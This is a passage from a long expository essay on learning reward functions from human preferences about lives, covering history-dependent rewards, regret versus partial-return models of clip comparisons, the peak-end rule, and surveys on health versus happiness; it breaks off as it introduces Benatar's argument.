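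Their suggestions are less helpful for the long drab life. One is to make excellent years worth vastly more than drab ones. But if every drab year is worth some fixed positive amount, this only increases the number of drab years needed to exceed the total value of an excellent life.

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, goes further by letting actual later events affect the value of earlier moments. Winning a major sports trophy is then worth less at the time if disgrace follows. Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, objects that we could not know how well someone is doing today until their life is over. He also argues that if the values 2, 4, 6, 8 leave out the connections between years, including those connections makes the totals unequal, so we are no longer discussing the original example. If the values already include the connections, the two lives are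 equally good and the shape does not matter. Hersch and Weltman would accept the first option. That is consistent, but it means nobody can work out the value of a year from that year alone.

### Putting the history into the state

Reinforcement learning has a more general way to save the sum, which is to include a record of everything that has happened so far in the description of each situation. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the formula

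r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h is the history so far, t is the next event, h·t is the history with t added at the end, and u is the value of a whole history. Each reward is the amount by which the latest event changes the value of the life up to that point. When we add up the rewards, all the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value of the whole life minus the value of an empty history, which we can set to zero.

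For example, suppose a life is worth the sum of the values of its years, plus half of every rise from one year to the next and minus half of every fall. The uphill life is then worth 23 and the downhill life 17.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uphill: value of the year alone | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Uphill: reward given the history | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 23 |
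| Downhill: value of the year alone | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Downhill: reward given the history | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 17 |

A year worth 4 earns a reward of 5 after a worse year and 3 after a better one. The same method works for any view about which lives are better that some function u can represent, including Velleman's, so it does not answer his argument. Additivity was a claim about lives because it fixed the value of each year independently of the others, whereas in this formula a year's reward depends on other years.

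It also changes what the rewards mean. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats rewards as a notation that gets its meaning from the preferences it represents. On that view, the 9 in the table is the number needed to make the total match the preferences, not a rating of what the last year was like to live through.

Bowling and colleagues also work out when a designer can do without the history. People's preferences must first satisfy four standard conditions, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made famous. People must be able to compare any two options, their preferences must not form cycles, adding the same chance of some third outcome to both options must not change which they prefer, and there must always be a gamble between a better and a worse option that they find exactly as good as one in the middle. The extra condition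 concerns what comes first. In its simplest form, it is

½(t·h₁) + ½h₂ ~ ½(t·h₂) + ½h₁

where t·h means that event t happens before history h, and ~ means that the person is indifferent between the two gambles.

Suppose a coin toss will give you either a successful adult life or a failed one, and you must decide in advance which one will follow a hard childhood. You have a 50% chance of the hard childhood either way, so if value is additive you should not care. But if you think that later success redeems early hardship, you will choose to have the hard childhood before the successful life. No reward function that looks only at the latest experience can represent that preference. Discounting later rewards does not help, because it can only shrink the difference between success and failure, and here the hard childhood makes that difference larger.

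Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reach a similar result in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. They therefore warn that a reward function inferred from someone's behaviour may not be adequate unless we are sure that their preferences meet the conditions.

A reward function that depends on a person's whole history is hard to learn. If each year can be at one of ten levels, an additive reward function needs ten numbers, and one that also takes the previous year into account needs about a hundred. A function of the whole history would need a number for each of the 10⁶⁰ possible histories of 60 years, almost none of which would appear in any dataset. Without further assumptions, the program could not use what it learned about one life to evaluate another. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may not be able to calculate such a reward.

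Researchers have therefore tried shorter summaries of the past. Early and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, assume that someone watching a trajectory builds up a hidden state that affects how they judge each new step, and they train a model to infer both that state and the rewards. Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, use a neural network that makes each reward depend on earlier steps and learns how much weight each step gets in the total. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) uses a machine with a limited number of memory states, which could record, for instance, whether a person has been through hardship.

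All of these take much less computation than a full history, but each can represent only some of the ways the past might matter. A machine that records only whether there was hardship would treat the election victory and the lottery win alike, unless its description of the later event already included whether the hardship had led to it.

### From parts to wholes

If additivity holds, choices between parts are enormously useful. With four possible levels for each year, there are 256 possible four-year lives. Comparisons between single years can reveal the gaps between the four levels, and a program can then rank all 256 lives without anyone having compared two of them. (Lives of different lengths are still a problem, because the comparisons do not fix the zero point.)

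If additivity fails, the same comparisons can be accurate and still give the wrong ranking of whole lives. Someone who values improvement as in the table will say that an 8 is better than a 6 and a 6 better than a 4, just as someone with additive preferences would. The fitted function will therefore score the uphill and downhill lives equally, at 20 each, however many single years the person compares.

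Longer parts can reveal the problem. By the rule in the table, a year at 2 followed by a year at 4 is worth 7, and the same two years in reverse order are worth 5. The Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 predicts that this person will choose the rising pair 88% of the time. An additive function gives both pairs the same score and predicts 50%, so it would fit the person's choices poorly. A function that also depended on the previous year could learn the rule from such pairs and then rank whole lives correctly.

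This works because the rule connects only neighbouring years. If a success at 50 redeems a struggle at 25, comparing two-year stretches will not reveal it, however many are compared, because no stretch contains both. The designer could describe the struggle alongside the later stretch, but would first have to suspect that it mattered, and people would then be judging that stretch in light of the rest of the life.

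Choices between whole lives have the opposite limitation. They may show that someone prefers the uphill life, but they do not show how to divide its 23 points among the four years, and 2, 5, 7, 9 is only one of many ways to do so. A system that has to decide what to do this year needs some such division.

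## What people judge when they compare fragments of behaviour

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people usually compare short fragments of behaviour rather than whole trajectories, and a program works out rewards for single steps that would explain their choices. Christiano and colleagues gave the method its present form in 2017. Riad Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare entire trajectories. Switching to short fragments produced about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

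### The training loop

The method repeatedly asks a person to pick between two clips, adjusts the rewards so that the total for each clip predicts the answers so far, and trains the system on the new rewards to produce new clips. At first the system acts more or less at random. To decide which pairs to show, the program trains several reward models on different samples of the answers and favours pairs on which their predictions differ most.

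When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning, the program learned just part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on and on. When they collected comparisons throughout training, 700 human answers nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 answers. The program never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

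Fitting sums of rewards to people's choices assumes that a person who picks a clip has added up the rewards inside it and considered nothing else.

### Three accounts of a judgement

A robot is in a corridor ten squares long, with a charger on the rightmost square. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the charger gives 10, so the highest total reward the robot can get from d steps away is 10 − d. In clip X, the robot starts eight steps from the charger and moves two steps closer. In clip Y, it starts three steps from the charger, moves one step further away and then returns.

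There are three main accounts of what a person might be judging:

- Partial return is the sum of the rewards in the clip, Σr.
- Regret is how far the clip falls short of the best available behaviour, V\*(start) − [Σr + V\*(end)], where V\* is the best return still achievable from a given situation. Lower is better.
- Bootstrapped return is the rewards so far plus the expected future, Σr + V(end), where V is the person's own estimate of what will follow.

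If the person's estimates are correct, the three accounts give three different predictions (with β = 1):

| | Clip X | Clip Y | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% each |
| Regret | 0 | 2 | 88% choose X |
| Bootstrapped return | 2 | 5 | 95% choose Y |

The same ambiguity arises when people compare fragments of lives. Suppose a refugee spends two years learning a language and training as a nurse, while an heir idles for two years and ends up as rich as before. If the years were equally pleasant for both, their partial returns are equal. The refugee does better when judged by regret, having made the most of a bad start, but the heir has the higher bootstrapped return because of better prospects. The survey question "Which do you prefer?" doesn't specify which of these measures to use.

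### A test with a delivery van

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested partial return against regret. They recruited 143 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them to drive a van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the trip. Ordinary road cost $1 a square and brick cost $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks.

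Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers excluded 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

Regret predicted these answers better than partial return did. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability given to a person's actual answer was about 57% for regret, 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The improvement is real but modest, and the figures show how noisy the answers were.

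A more flexible model estimated from the data how much weight people gave each component. With the weight on the rewards inside the clip set to 1, the value of the end point had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting point −0.53. Pure regret would require 1 and −1, and bootstrapped return with correct estimates would require 1 and 0. So people gave the van's end point almost as much weight as what happened on the way, and gave its starting point about half the weight that regret requires. This is clear evidence against partial return, but it hardly distinguishes regret from bootstrapped return.

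The choice of account also affected what the program learned. On a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible, a van trained on the first 1,437 answers scored 0.999 when the program assumed regret and −12.7 when it assumed partial return. Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. If that constant makes the reward for each step positive, the van maximises its total reward by never reaching its destination.

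The researchers added clips in which the trip ended early and fixed the reward after the end at zero. Both methods then learned to drive almost perfectly from a few hundred answers, though the regret-based method more often did so with fewer. The equivalent for lives would be to score being dead as zero, as health economists do. Knox and colleagues call their fix imperfect because people may not value the time after the end at zero.

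The researchers could compare these accounts only because they had set the rewards themselves and told people what they were, which nobody can do for the events of a person's life.

### Why regret can identify a reward function

Knox and colleagues also ask which account would be most informative if people followed it exactly. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers would lead to a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. For regret, the proof is short:

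1. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is the best available, and positive regret otherwise.
2. People who judge by regret therefore choose a flawless clip over a flawed one more than half the time.
3. With every possible pair in the data, the top-ranked clips are exactly the flawless ones.
4. Those clips show which actions are best in each situation.
5. Any reward function that reproduces the answers must have the same top-ranked clips, and so the same best actions.

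The proof guarantees the right behaviour rather than the right numbers, so it doesn't show that the scores measure welfare.

Partial return can fail this test. Suppose a safe option is worth 0, and a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 on average and the safe option would be better. But someone who compares outcomes without error will prefer winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so we can't tell from their answers whether to gamble. Similarly, everyone may prefer a thriving business to a steady job and a steady job to bankruptcy, but we can't tell from those preferences whether to start a business.

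Someone who judges by regret evaluates the decision rather than its result. With a prize of 11, they prefer the gamble to the safe option even when the gamble loses. Random errors in people's choices can make partial return work here, because they show how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, but only if the errors follow the assumed formula.

To judge by regret, people have to recognise the best available behaviour when they see it, which was difficult even in the delivery task. It is harder still when a 25-year-old is choosing a career, because nobody knows what the best available life for that person is.

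### Mistaking advantage for reward

Developers have generally fitted rewards as though people judged by partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that if people actually judge by regret, the program learns the advantage of each action instead of the reward. The advantage is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for any other. In the corridor, a step towards the charger has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2.

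A robot that treats these numbers as rewards will still go to the charger, because any other route loses points. More generally, Knox and colleagues prove that if the highest reward available in every situation is exactly zero, always taking the action with the highest reward is optimal. They suggest that this is why the usual method works so well even though it describes human judgement poorly.

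Errors in the estimated advantages cause the problem. Suppose every estimate is 1.5 too high. A step away from the charger then scores −0.5 and a step back scores 1.5, so the robot gains 1 from each round trip and has no incentive to reach the charger. If the errors instead make every loop lose reward, the system will end the task even when it would do better to continue. Treating advantages as rewards and taking the action with the highest advantage gave different results in only 75 of 1,080 simulated training runs, and 73 of those differences went in the direction this explanation predicts.

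The same reinterpretation would justify how developers usually train chatbots. They fit a reward to single replies and train the model to maximise it one reply at a time, as if the rest of the conversation did not matter. This is hard to justify if people judge by partial return, but it is right if they judge by regret, because the advantage of a reply already includes its effect on what follows.

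The confusion would, however, be a serious problem for measuring welfare. Someone who makes the best possible decisions during a famine has an advantage of zero every year, as does someone who makes the best possible decisions with a fortune. If people compare parts of lives by how well the person used their opportunities, the fitted function will imply that these two are equally well off. It could still be useful for advising either of them on what to do next.

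### Separating goals from beliefs

Regret can also lead to wrong inferences when people misunderstand the world. Suppose someone wrongly believes that the corridor is a loop, so that stepping off its left end leads straight to the charger. The square eight steps from the charger then seems only two steps away. To this person, clip X looks like a robot walking away from its goal, so they will tend to choose Y. A program that uses the corridor's true layout, and is built on the assumption that the person knows that layout, may infer that the person wants the robot at the left end.

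*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) avoids this mistake by using bootstrapped return. The program fits two functions at once, a reward function r for what happens in the clip and a value function V for what the person expects afterwards. The false belief shows up in V as a high value for squares near the left end. The developer can then discard V and train the robot on r, using correct information about the corridor.

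Comparing clips that end on the same square helps separate the two functions, because V cancels and only the rewards can explain the choice.

The proof that this works needs two main assumptions. The person's preferences between endless futures must fit some reward function, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first to the one they imagine following the second. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions r and V fits the person's choices, and any r from such a pair ranks futures correctly, no matter how wrong the person's beliefs about the world are.

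Both assumptions are harder to accept for lives. The first is additivity again, which Velleman rejects. The second requires, among other things, that what happens in a clip doesn't affect the long-run average, but a serious injury at 20 may affect every later year. In the proof, the fitted reward is the true reward minus the average that the person expects in the long run. Subtracting this average does no harm when futures are endless, but lives end, and when they differ in length the subtraction could give a mildly pleasant year a negative score just because the person was used to better ones.

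Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people with the same goal on a 5 × 5 grid, one of whom believed that walking through a wall led to the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons, a large number for 25 squares, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when the two clips being compared ended on the same square.

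They also work out whether a program would learn an acceptable reward function from unlimited data if it misread what people were judging. "No" means that it might fail:

| What people judge | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
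| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption here, although it does not help if people judge by regret and are wrong about the world. The delivery study suggests that people make some allowance for the starting point. Marklund and Van Roy say their model could include this by adding a term for where the clip begins.

Their other evidence that people look ahead is weaker. They point out that the rewards fitted by Christiano and colleagues were positive for behaviour that usually led to reward later. But the original paper describes this result when discussing training on 1,400 simulated answers, and those answers depended only on the rewards inside each clip.

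Separating goals from beliefs would be valuable when learning from people's judgements about their lives. Suppose people prefer a year that ends in a promotion because they overestimate how happy the promotion will make them. A program that assumes people judge by partial return will learn that promotions are good in themselves. A program that assumes they judge by bootstrapped return can attribute the overestimate to V and discard it, provided it also has comparisons of what life is like after a promotion.

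But V absorbs anything that depends only on the final moment, not just beliefs about the future. If people give extra weight to endings, as the peak-end rule in psychology holds, the program will discard that weight too. This corrects the answers if the extra weight is a bias, but loses something important if endings really do matter.

People's expectations also depend on whom they are watching. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long detour. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. The paper replaces the best possible behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour the person expects from the system. In an experiment, changing what people believed the system could do changed their preferences. Likewise, how good a year spent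 writing a novel looks may depend on how talented we think the writer is.

### Comparing full trajectories

If two trajectories have the same starting situation and the same final situation, V(start) and V(end) cancel in every formula, so all three accounts predict the same choice as long as chance plays no part. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use full trajectories for this reason in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They simulated people's answers, and calculating regret for their tasks would have taken too much computation. With full trajectories, they could compare total rewards without assuming that people ignore the future.

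Two possible lives of one person come close to meeting these conditions, since both start at the same birth and end in death, but the lives of two different people do not, because one may have had a much better start. Luck can also make the accounts disagree. Someone who stakes their savings on a lottery and wins may have a better life than someone who sensibly refuses to play, but the person who refused ranks higher when judged by regret.

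The drawback is that a single answer has to cover everything that happened. In the longest task that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, controlling insulin for a simulated patient, a trajectory lasts 5,760 steps. They suspect that some of the noise in their results came from the credit assignment problem, which is the problem of working out which steps made the difference.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) estimates a total score for each trajectory, divides it equally among the steps, and then averages the shares for each type of step. Suppose an ordinary year is worth 6 and a year in prison −4. A trajectory of ten ordinary years then totals 60, and one of nine ordinary years and a year in prison totals 50. Dividing these totals equally gives the prison year a score of 5 and an ordinary year an average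 of about 5.5. The prison year still scores lower, but the gap has shrunk from 10 to about 0.5.

Solving for both kinds of year at once would recover 6 and −4, because the two histories differ in only one year. Real lives rarely differ in only one way. If illness, debt and divorce usually occur together, comparisons of whole lives may show that the combination is bad but not how much each contributes.

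Clip length is therefore a compromise. Christiano and colleagues found that the program learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Very short clips were inefficient because people needed time to understand what they were seeing. In simulations by Knox and colleagues with clips of 1 to 20 steps, longer clips improved learning under partial return, and at 20 steps the results were close to those under regret. The same trade-off applies to lives, but a fragment long enough to include the consequences of a decision may have to cover decades.

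## What sways people when they compare whole lives

Asking about whole lives avoids having to decide where to divide a life, but a survey has to describe each life in a few sentences. People's answers vary with how the life ends, how long a period the question covers, and their own health and happiness. Each influence could be a bias, or could reflect something people value that a sum of yearly rewards leaves out.

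### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

Research on endings began with experiences much shorter than a life. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 students pleasant and unpleasant film clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier or a medical film of an amputation. Each student saw some clips in a version of about half a minute and others in a version about three times as long. The students moved a sliding knob during each clip to show how they felt, then marked on a line how much pleasure or displeasure it had given them overall.

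Tripling the length of an unpleasant clip raised the average rating of displeasure only from 55 to 65 out of 100, far less than if people had added up their feelings over time. Even that rise had another explanation, because the students felt worse as the long clips went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman allowed for how people felt at the most intense moment and at the end, the correlation between length and overall rating was −0.02 for unpleasant clips and 0.06 for pleasant ones. They call this duration neglect, meaning that the length of an experience has little or no effect of its own on how people judge it afterwards. The students had noticed the difference in length, estimating that the long clips lasted about twice as long as the short ones.

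According to the peak-end rule, people judge an experience by its most intense moment and its last one. In an experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read a stranger's discomfort ratings, given every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second series contains all the discomfort of the first plus five more minutes of it. The second series has a higher total (19 versus 15) but a lower average of peak and end (6 versus 8). Judgements like this violate what Fredrickson and Kahneman call temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding misery should make an experience worse and adding pleasure should make it better.

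Later evidence supports duration neglect more clearly than it supports a special role for endings. Even in the film study, the end of an unpleasant clip predicted nothing beyond what the peak did. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's overall judgement of it. Duration had essentially no effect. But the average of the whole experience predicted judgements about as well as the peak and end did. An average also ignores length, so this result supports duration neglect without showing that people ignore the middle of an experience.

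The peak-end rule also has limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites one study in which the effect of peaks and ends weakened between three and seven weeks after the event, and another in which people judging whole days largely ignored how the day ended. Back (2025) found that the effects of peaks and ends on reported well-being depend on how general the question is and on whether a "peak" or an "end" means a moment, a day or a week.

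### Adding years to a good life and to a terrible one

*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports the experiment behind Lives A and B. Across three studies, people rated a wonderful life higher if it ended suddenly than if it continued for a few mildly pleasant years. The paper calls this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it continued for some moderately bad years. The paper calls this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps. Both effects were weaker when the milder years came in the middle of the life.

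LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a study guide to Kahneman's book, describes one of the lives, that of Jen, who never married, had no children, was extremely happy, and died instantly and painlessly in a car crash. Some people read that she died at 30 and others that she died at 60. In another version she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less so than the years before. Whether Jen died at 30 or 60 made no difference to people's judgements of her total happiness, but adding the five pleasant years lowered those judgements substantially.

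Three simple rules make different predictions about such lives, using the invented yearly values from before:

| | Total | Average per year | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life A: 60 years at 9 | 540 | 9 | 9 |
| Life B: the same, then 5 years at 3 | 555 | about 8.5 | 6 |
| Life B with the 5 weaker years in the middle | 555 | about 8.5 | 9 |
| Half of Life A: 30 years at 9 | 270 | 9 | 9 |

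People may rate lives by something like an average that gives extra weight to the end. Moving the weaker years to the middle shrank the effect. It would have made no difference if people used a plain average, and would have removed the effect completely if they used only the peak and the end. The ratings clearly did not follow the total, which favours B over A and 60 years over 30.

An additive reward function fitted to these judgements would get welfare badly wrong. It would again give mildly pleasant years a negative reward, and it would have to give moderately bad years a positive one, because people rate a terrible life higher when such years are added. It would therefore score a moderately bad year above a mildly pleasant one.

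Neglecting duration looks like a clear mistake. If 30 more extremely happy years would have added nothing to Jen's life, she lost nothing by dying at 30, which hardly anyone believes. But different people rated the two ages, so nobody said that the two lives were equally good. Some may have judged Jen's happiness by what they would expect for someone her age. People who saw both lives would presumably choose the longer one, which is a reason to prefer comparisons to separate ratings.

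But comparisons don't always help. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, describe an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree but remained unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, people tended to choose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

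Kahneman and Riis think that such choices rest on an illusion. They imagine someone who listens happily to a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disk makes a shocking noise. The noise ruins only the memory of the experience, though people often say it ruined the whole experience. That seems right about the symphony, but it is less clear how it applies to Jen, since the people rating her life had only just read about it and were not remembering it.

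Kahneman and Riis also distinguish the order of events from the order of feelings. A heavy lunch before a hard game of tennis is worse than the same lunch afterwards, because the order changes how the game feels. Once the number for each moment includes this effect, they argue, the order of the moments does not affect the total. On this account, adding five mildly pleasant years to a life cannot reduce its total happiness. Yet Kahneman and Riis accept that people care deeply about the story of their life, and the philosophical case that a life's shape matters starts from this concern. *What makes a life meaningful?* found that people judge how meaningful a life is partly by how its elements are ordered and whether they form a coherent whole.

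Whether such a judgement is a mistake therefore depends on what people were asked. Someone who calls B a worse life may be expressing a value that additivity leaves out. Someone who says that Jen experienced less total happiness because she had five extra pleasant years is making a mistake, unless they took "total happiness" to mean something like how happy the life was overall.

People who read that Jen's last years were less pleasant may also have imagined an illness or a loss that the description didn't mention. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* explains the preference for improving lives in a similar way, attributing it to features that often accompany an upward slope rather than to the slope itself. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the three studies, and one that gave a reason for the less pleasant years would be especially useful.

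### Events after death

Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, extended research on endings to events after a person's death. They asked 68 students to rate 18 short life stories from 0 to 100, and two of the lives appeared both with and without such an event. Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease, and the world praises him until he dies at 75. In the longer version, people learn after his death that the drug causes serious birth defects. Jose, a political activist, goes to prison as a traitor at 35 and dies there at 75. In the longer version, his country recognises him as a hero after his death.

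| | How good the life is | Total happiness in the life |
|---|---|---|
| Alex, up to his death | 86 | 85 |
| Alex, with the drug later discredited | 58 | 72 |
| Jose, up to his death | 25 | 30 |
| Jose, later a national hero | 46 | 39 |

These shifts are much larger than the normal variation in the students' answers. When the students rated another life twice, at the start and at the end, their average ratings changed by less than 3 points.

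The change in how good the lives seem may well reflect something people value. Alex wanted to cure people, and on some preference theories it is bad for him if that wish fails, even if he never finds out. A function that adds up rewards over the years he lived cannot count that failure. Hersch and Weltman's additive theory also implies that Alex's life was equally good in both versions, so its defenders would have to dismiss a drop of 28 points as a mistake.

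The change in the happiness ratings is much harder to defend, because nothing that happens after Alex's death can affect how happy he was. Rozin and Stellar suggest that a worse impression of the whole life may have affected the happiness ratings, or that the students found it hard to set aside something Alex never knew. Some may not have understood "total happiness" as a sum of experience, which would also make the ratings of Jen's life harder to interpret. But the happiness ratings changed only about half as much as the goodness ratings, so the students treated the two questions differently.

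Another possible explanation is that people prefer lives that make good stories. To test this, Rozin and Stellar asked 38 other students how interesting each life would be as a film or book. Their answers had almost no correlation with how good the lives seemed (0.06). The life rated least interesting was that of a man who works hard, raises two children, goes fly-fishing and retires at 65, and it ranked second for goodness.

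### An hour or a lifetime

In Mogilner and Norton (2018), in *Preferences for experienced versus remembered happiness*, the influence comes from the length of time that the question covers. Across five studies, 3,351 people chose between two kinds of happiness. Experienced happiness means feeling happy from moment to moment, while remembered happiness means feeling happy when you look back. In the first study, each of 1,145 Americans made this choice for one randomly assigned period:

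| Period | Share choosing experienced happiness |
|---|---|
| Next hour | 49% |
| Today | 48% |
| This year | 65% |
| Whole life | 79% |

Because the groups were random, the gap between 49% and 79% suggests that at least 30% of people would choose experienced happiness for their life but remembered happiness for their next hour. A Bradley–Terry model would score experienced happiness about 1.3 higher than remembered happiness if it were fitted to the answers about lives, but would score the two almost equally if it were fitted to the answers about the next hour. Yet someone who chose remembered happiness hour after hour would end up with the kind of life that most people reject.

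Impatience does not seem to explain why more people chose experienced happiness for a whole life (78%) than for the next hour (52%). You can start enjoying the memory of the next hour in an hour's time, but you would have to wait decades to look back happily on your whole life. To test whether this wait mattered, Mogilner and Norton asked some people about an hour in the last year of their life, which involves a similarly long wait. Of these people, 54% chose experienced happiness, much closer to the share for the next hour than for a whole life.

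The same result weakens a more sensible justification for the pattern. Giving up an hour's enjoyment for a good memory can be worthwhile if you will enjoy the memory for 40 years, whereas no time is left to look back on a whole life. But little time is left after an hour in the last year of life either, and people were about as willing to give up that hour's enjoyment for a memory as they were the next hour's. This does not rule out the justification, since even a few months of remembering is much longer than an hour.

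When explaining their choice, more than half of those who chose experienced happiness in the first study mentioned living in the moment. Those who chose remembered happiness tended to say that it lasts longer or that they treasure their memories. Mogilner and Norton had expected a question about a whole life to bring people's general philosophy to mind, and a question about an hour to make them think more about their circumstances. If that is what happened, the answer about a whole life isn't obviously the better guide, because it could reflect either a considered view of how to live or a popular slogan.

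One of the other studies comes closer to showing an error. Two weeks before a week-long holiday, students saw the week highlighted on a calendar and chose between a holiday that would make them happy at the time and one that would make them happy when they remembered it. Happiness at the time was chosen by 60% of those who saw a calendar of the whole year, which made the week look short, and by 77% of those who saw a single month, which made it look long. The holiday was the same, so no theory of welfare can justify the difference. But each group had only about 60 students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

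### The respondent's own health and happiness

In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 2,005 people in the UK and 2,003 in the US to choose between two lives. In one you feel happy but have poor physical health, and in the other you have excellent physical health but do not feel happy. Both lives are equally long and stay the same throughout, so the order of the years cannot matter. Two further pairs replaced feeling happy with either feeling satisfied with your life or feeling that what you do is worthwhile.

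Across all three pairs, about 50% of answers in the UK and 54% in the US favoured the life with high well-being and poor health. The figures were about three points higher when people chose for a friend. Choices differed greatly between people. For each factor, the table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the life with high well-being, with the other factors held constant. Figures in brackets are too small to distinguish from chance.

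| | UK, for self | UK, for a friend | US, for self | US, for a friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in poor rather than excellent physical health | +33.5 | +15.9 | +34.0 | (+1.5) |
| Rating one's own happiness yesterday one point higher | +3.0 | (+0.9) | +1.8 | (+0.5) |
| Reading about adaptation to illness | (+2.1) | +6.2 | +7.3 | +6.8 |
| Being 60 or over rather than under 30 | −23.7 | −23.4 | −24.9 | −20.0 |

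People therefore tended to choose what they already had, whether that was health or happiness. The gap for health is very large, and a five-point difference on the happiness scale corresponds to a gap of 15 percentage points in the UK and 9 in the US. General optimism about one's own life wouldn't produce this pattern, because both options describe the respondent's own life.

Healthy people may not realise how well others adapt to illness. To test this, Adler and colleagues gave a random half of the sample two paragraphs explaining that many people with chronic illness or disability regain their earlier level of happiness and live fulfilling lives. This changed some answers, but the effect was far smaller than the gap between people in poor and excellent health. It was also clearer in the US, and in choices for a friend, than when people in the UK chose for themselves. Ignorance of adaptation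 may still matter, since so short a text is unlikely to change how someone imagines being ill.

Knowing from experience that one can be happy without being healthy can't fully explain the gap, at least in the US. If people in poor health chose differently because they knew this, they should apply the same knowledge to their friends. But the US gap of 34 points almost disappeared when people chose for a friend. In the UK, about half of the gap remained.

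Some of the gap could still reflect different values rather than mistakes. On a preference theory, the happy life may be better for one person and the healthy life better for another. People who have always cared less about their health may be more likely to be in poor health, so the survey does not show that illness changed anyone's preference. Hedonism leaves less room for disagreement, since both lives are constant and only one is happy. On that theory, almost half the answers were mistaken, unless people doubted that anyone could be happy in poor health.

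People's overall preference between health and happiness is not very stable either. Adler and colleagues report that an earlier survey of 13,000 people in the two countries, published in 2017, found that most people preferred a life high in well-being to one high in income, family, career or education, but about two thirds of responses favoured health over well-being. In the UK, 29% to 43% chose well-being over health, depending on the survey's wording. The equivalent figures in 2021, without the text on adaptation, were 45% to 57%. The later survey again found that people choose happiness more often for others than for themselves, but it did not reproduce the clear majority for health.

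A reward function fitted to people's choices between whole lives depends heavily on who answers. Suppose 40% of people in excellent health choose the happy, unhealthy life, and the share is 34 points higher among people in poor health (the 40% is invented). A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the healthy group gives that life a reward 0.4 lower than the other life's, while one fitted to the unhealthy group gives it a reward about 1 higher. Including each person's health in the data would reveal the disagreement, but we would still have to decide which group's ranking to use for someone who is healthy now and may be ill later.

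## Do people overrate their own lives?

People who tend to choose the kind of life they already have may do so because they overrate it. In *Better Never to Have Been*, the philosopher David Benatar (2006) argues that nearly everyone overrates their own life. He uses findings from psychology to explain why, and argues that this bias leads people to resist his view that coming into existence is a serious harm. The findings matter to anyone who fits a reward function to judgements about lives, even someone who finds his view absurd.

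### Benatar's argument

The part of the argument that concerns self-assessment has three premises and a conclusion:

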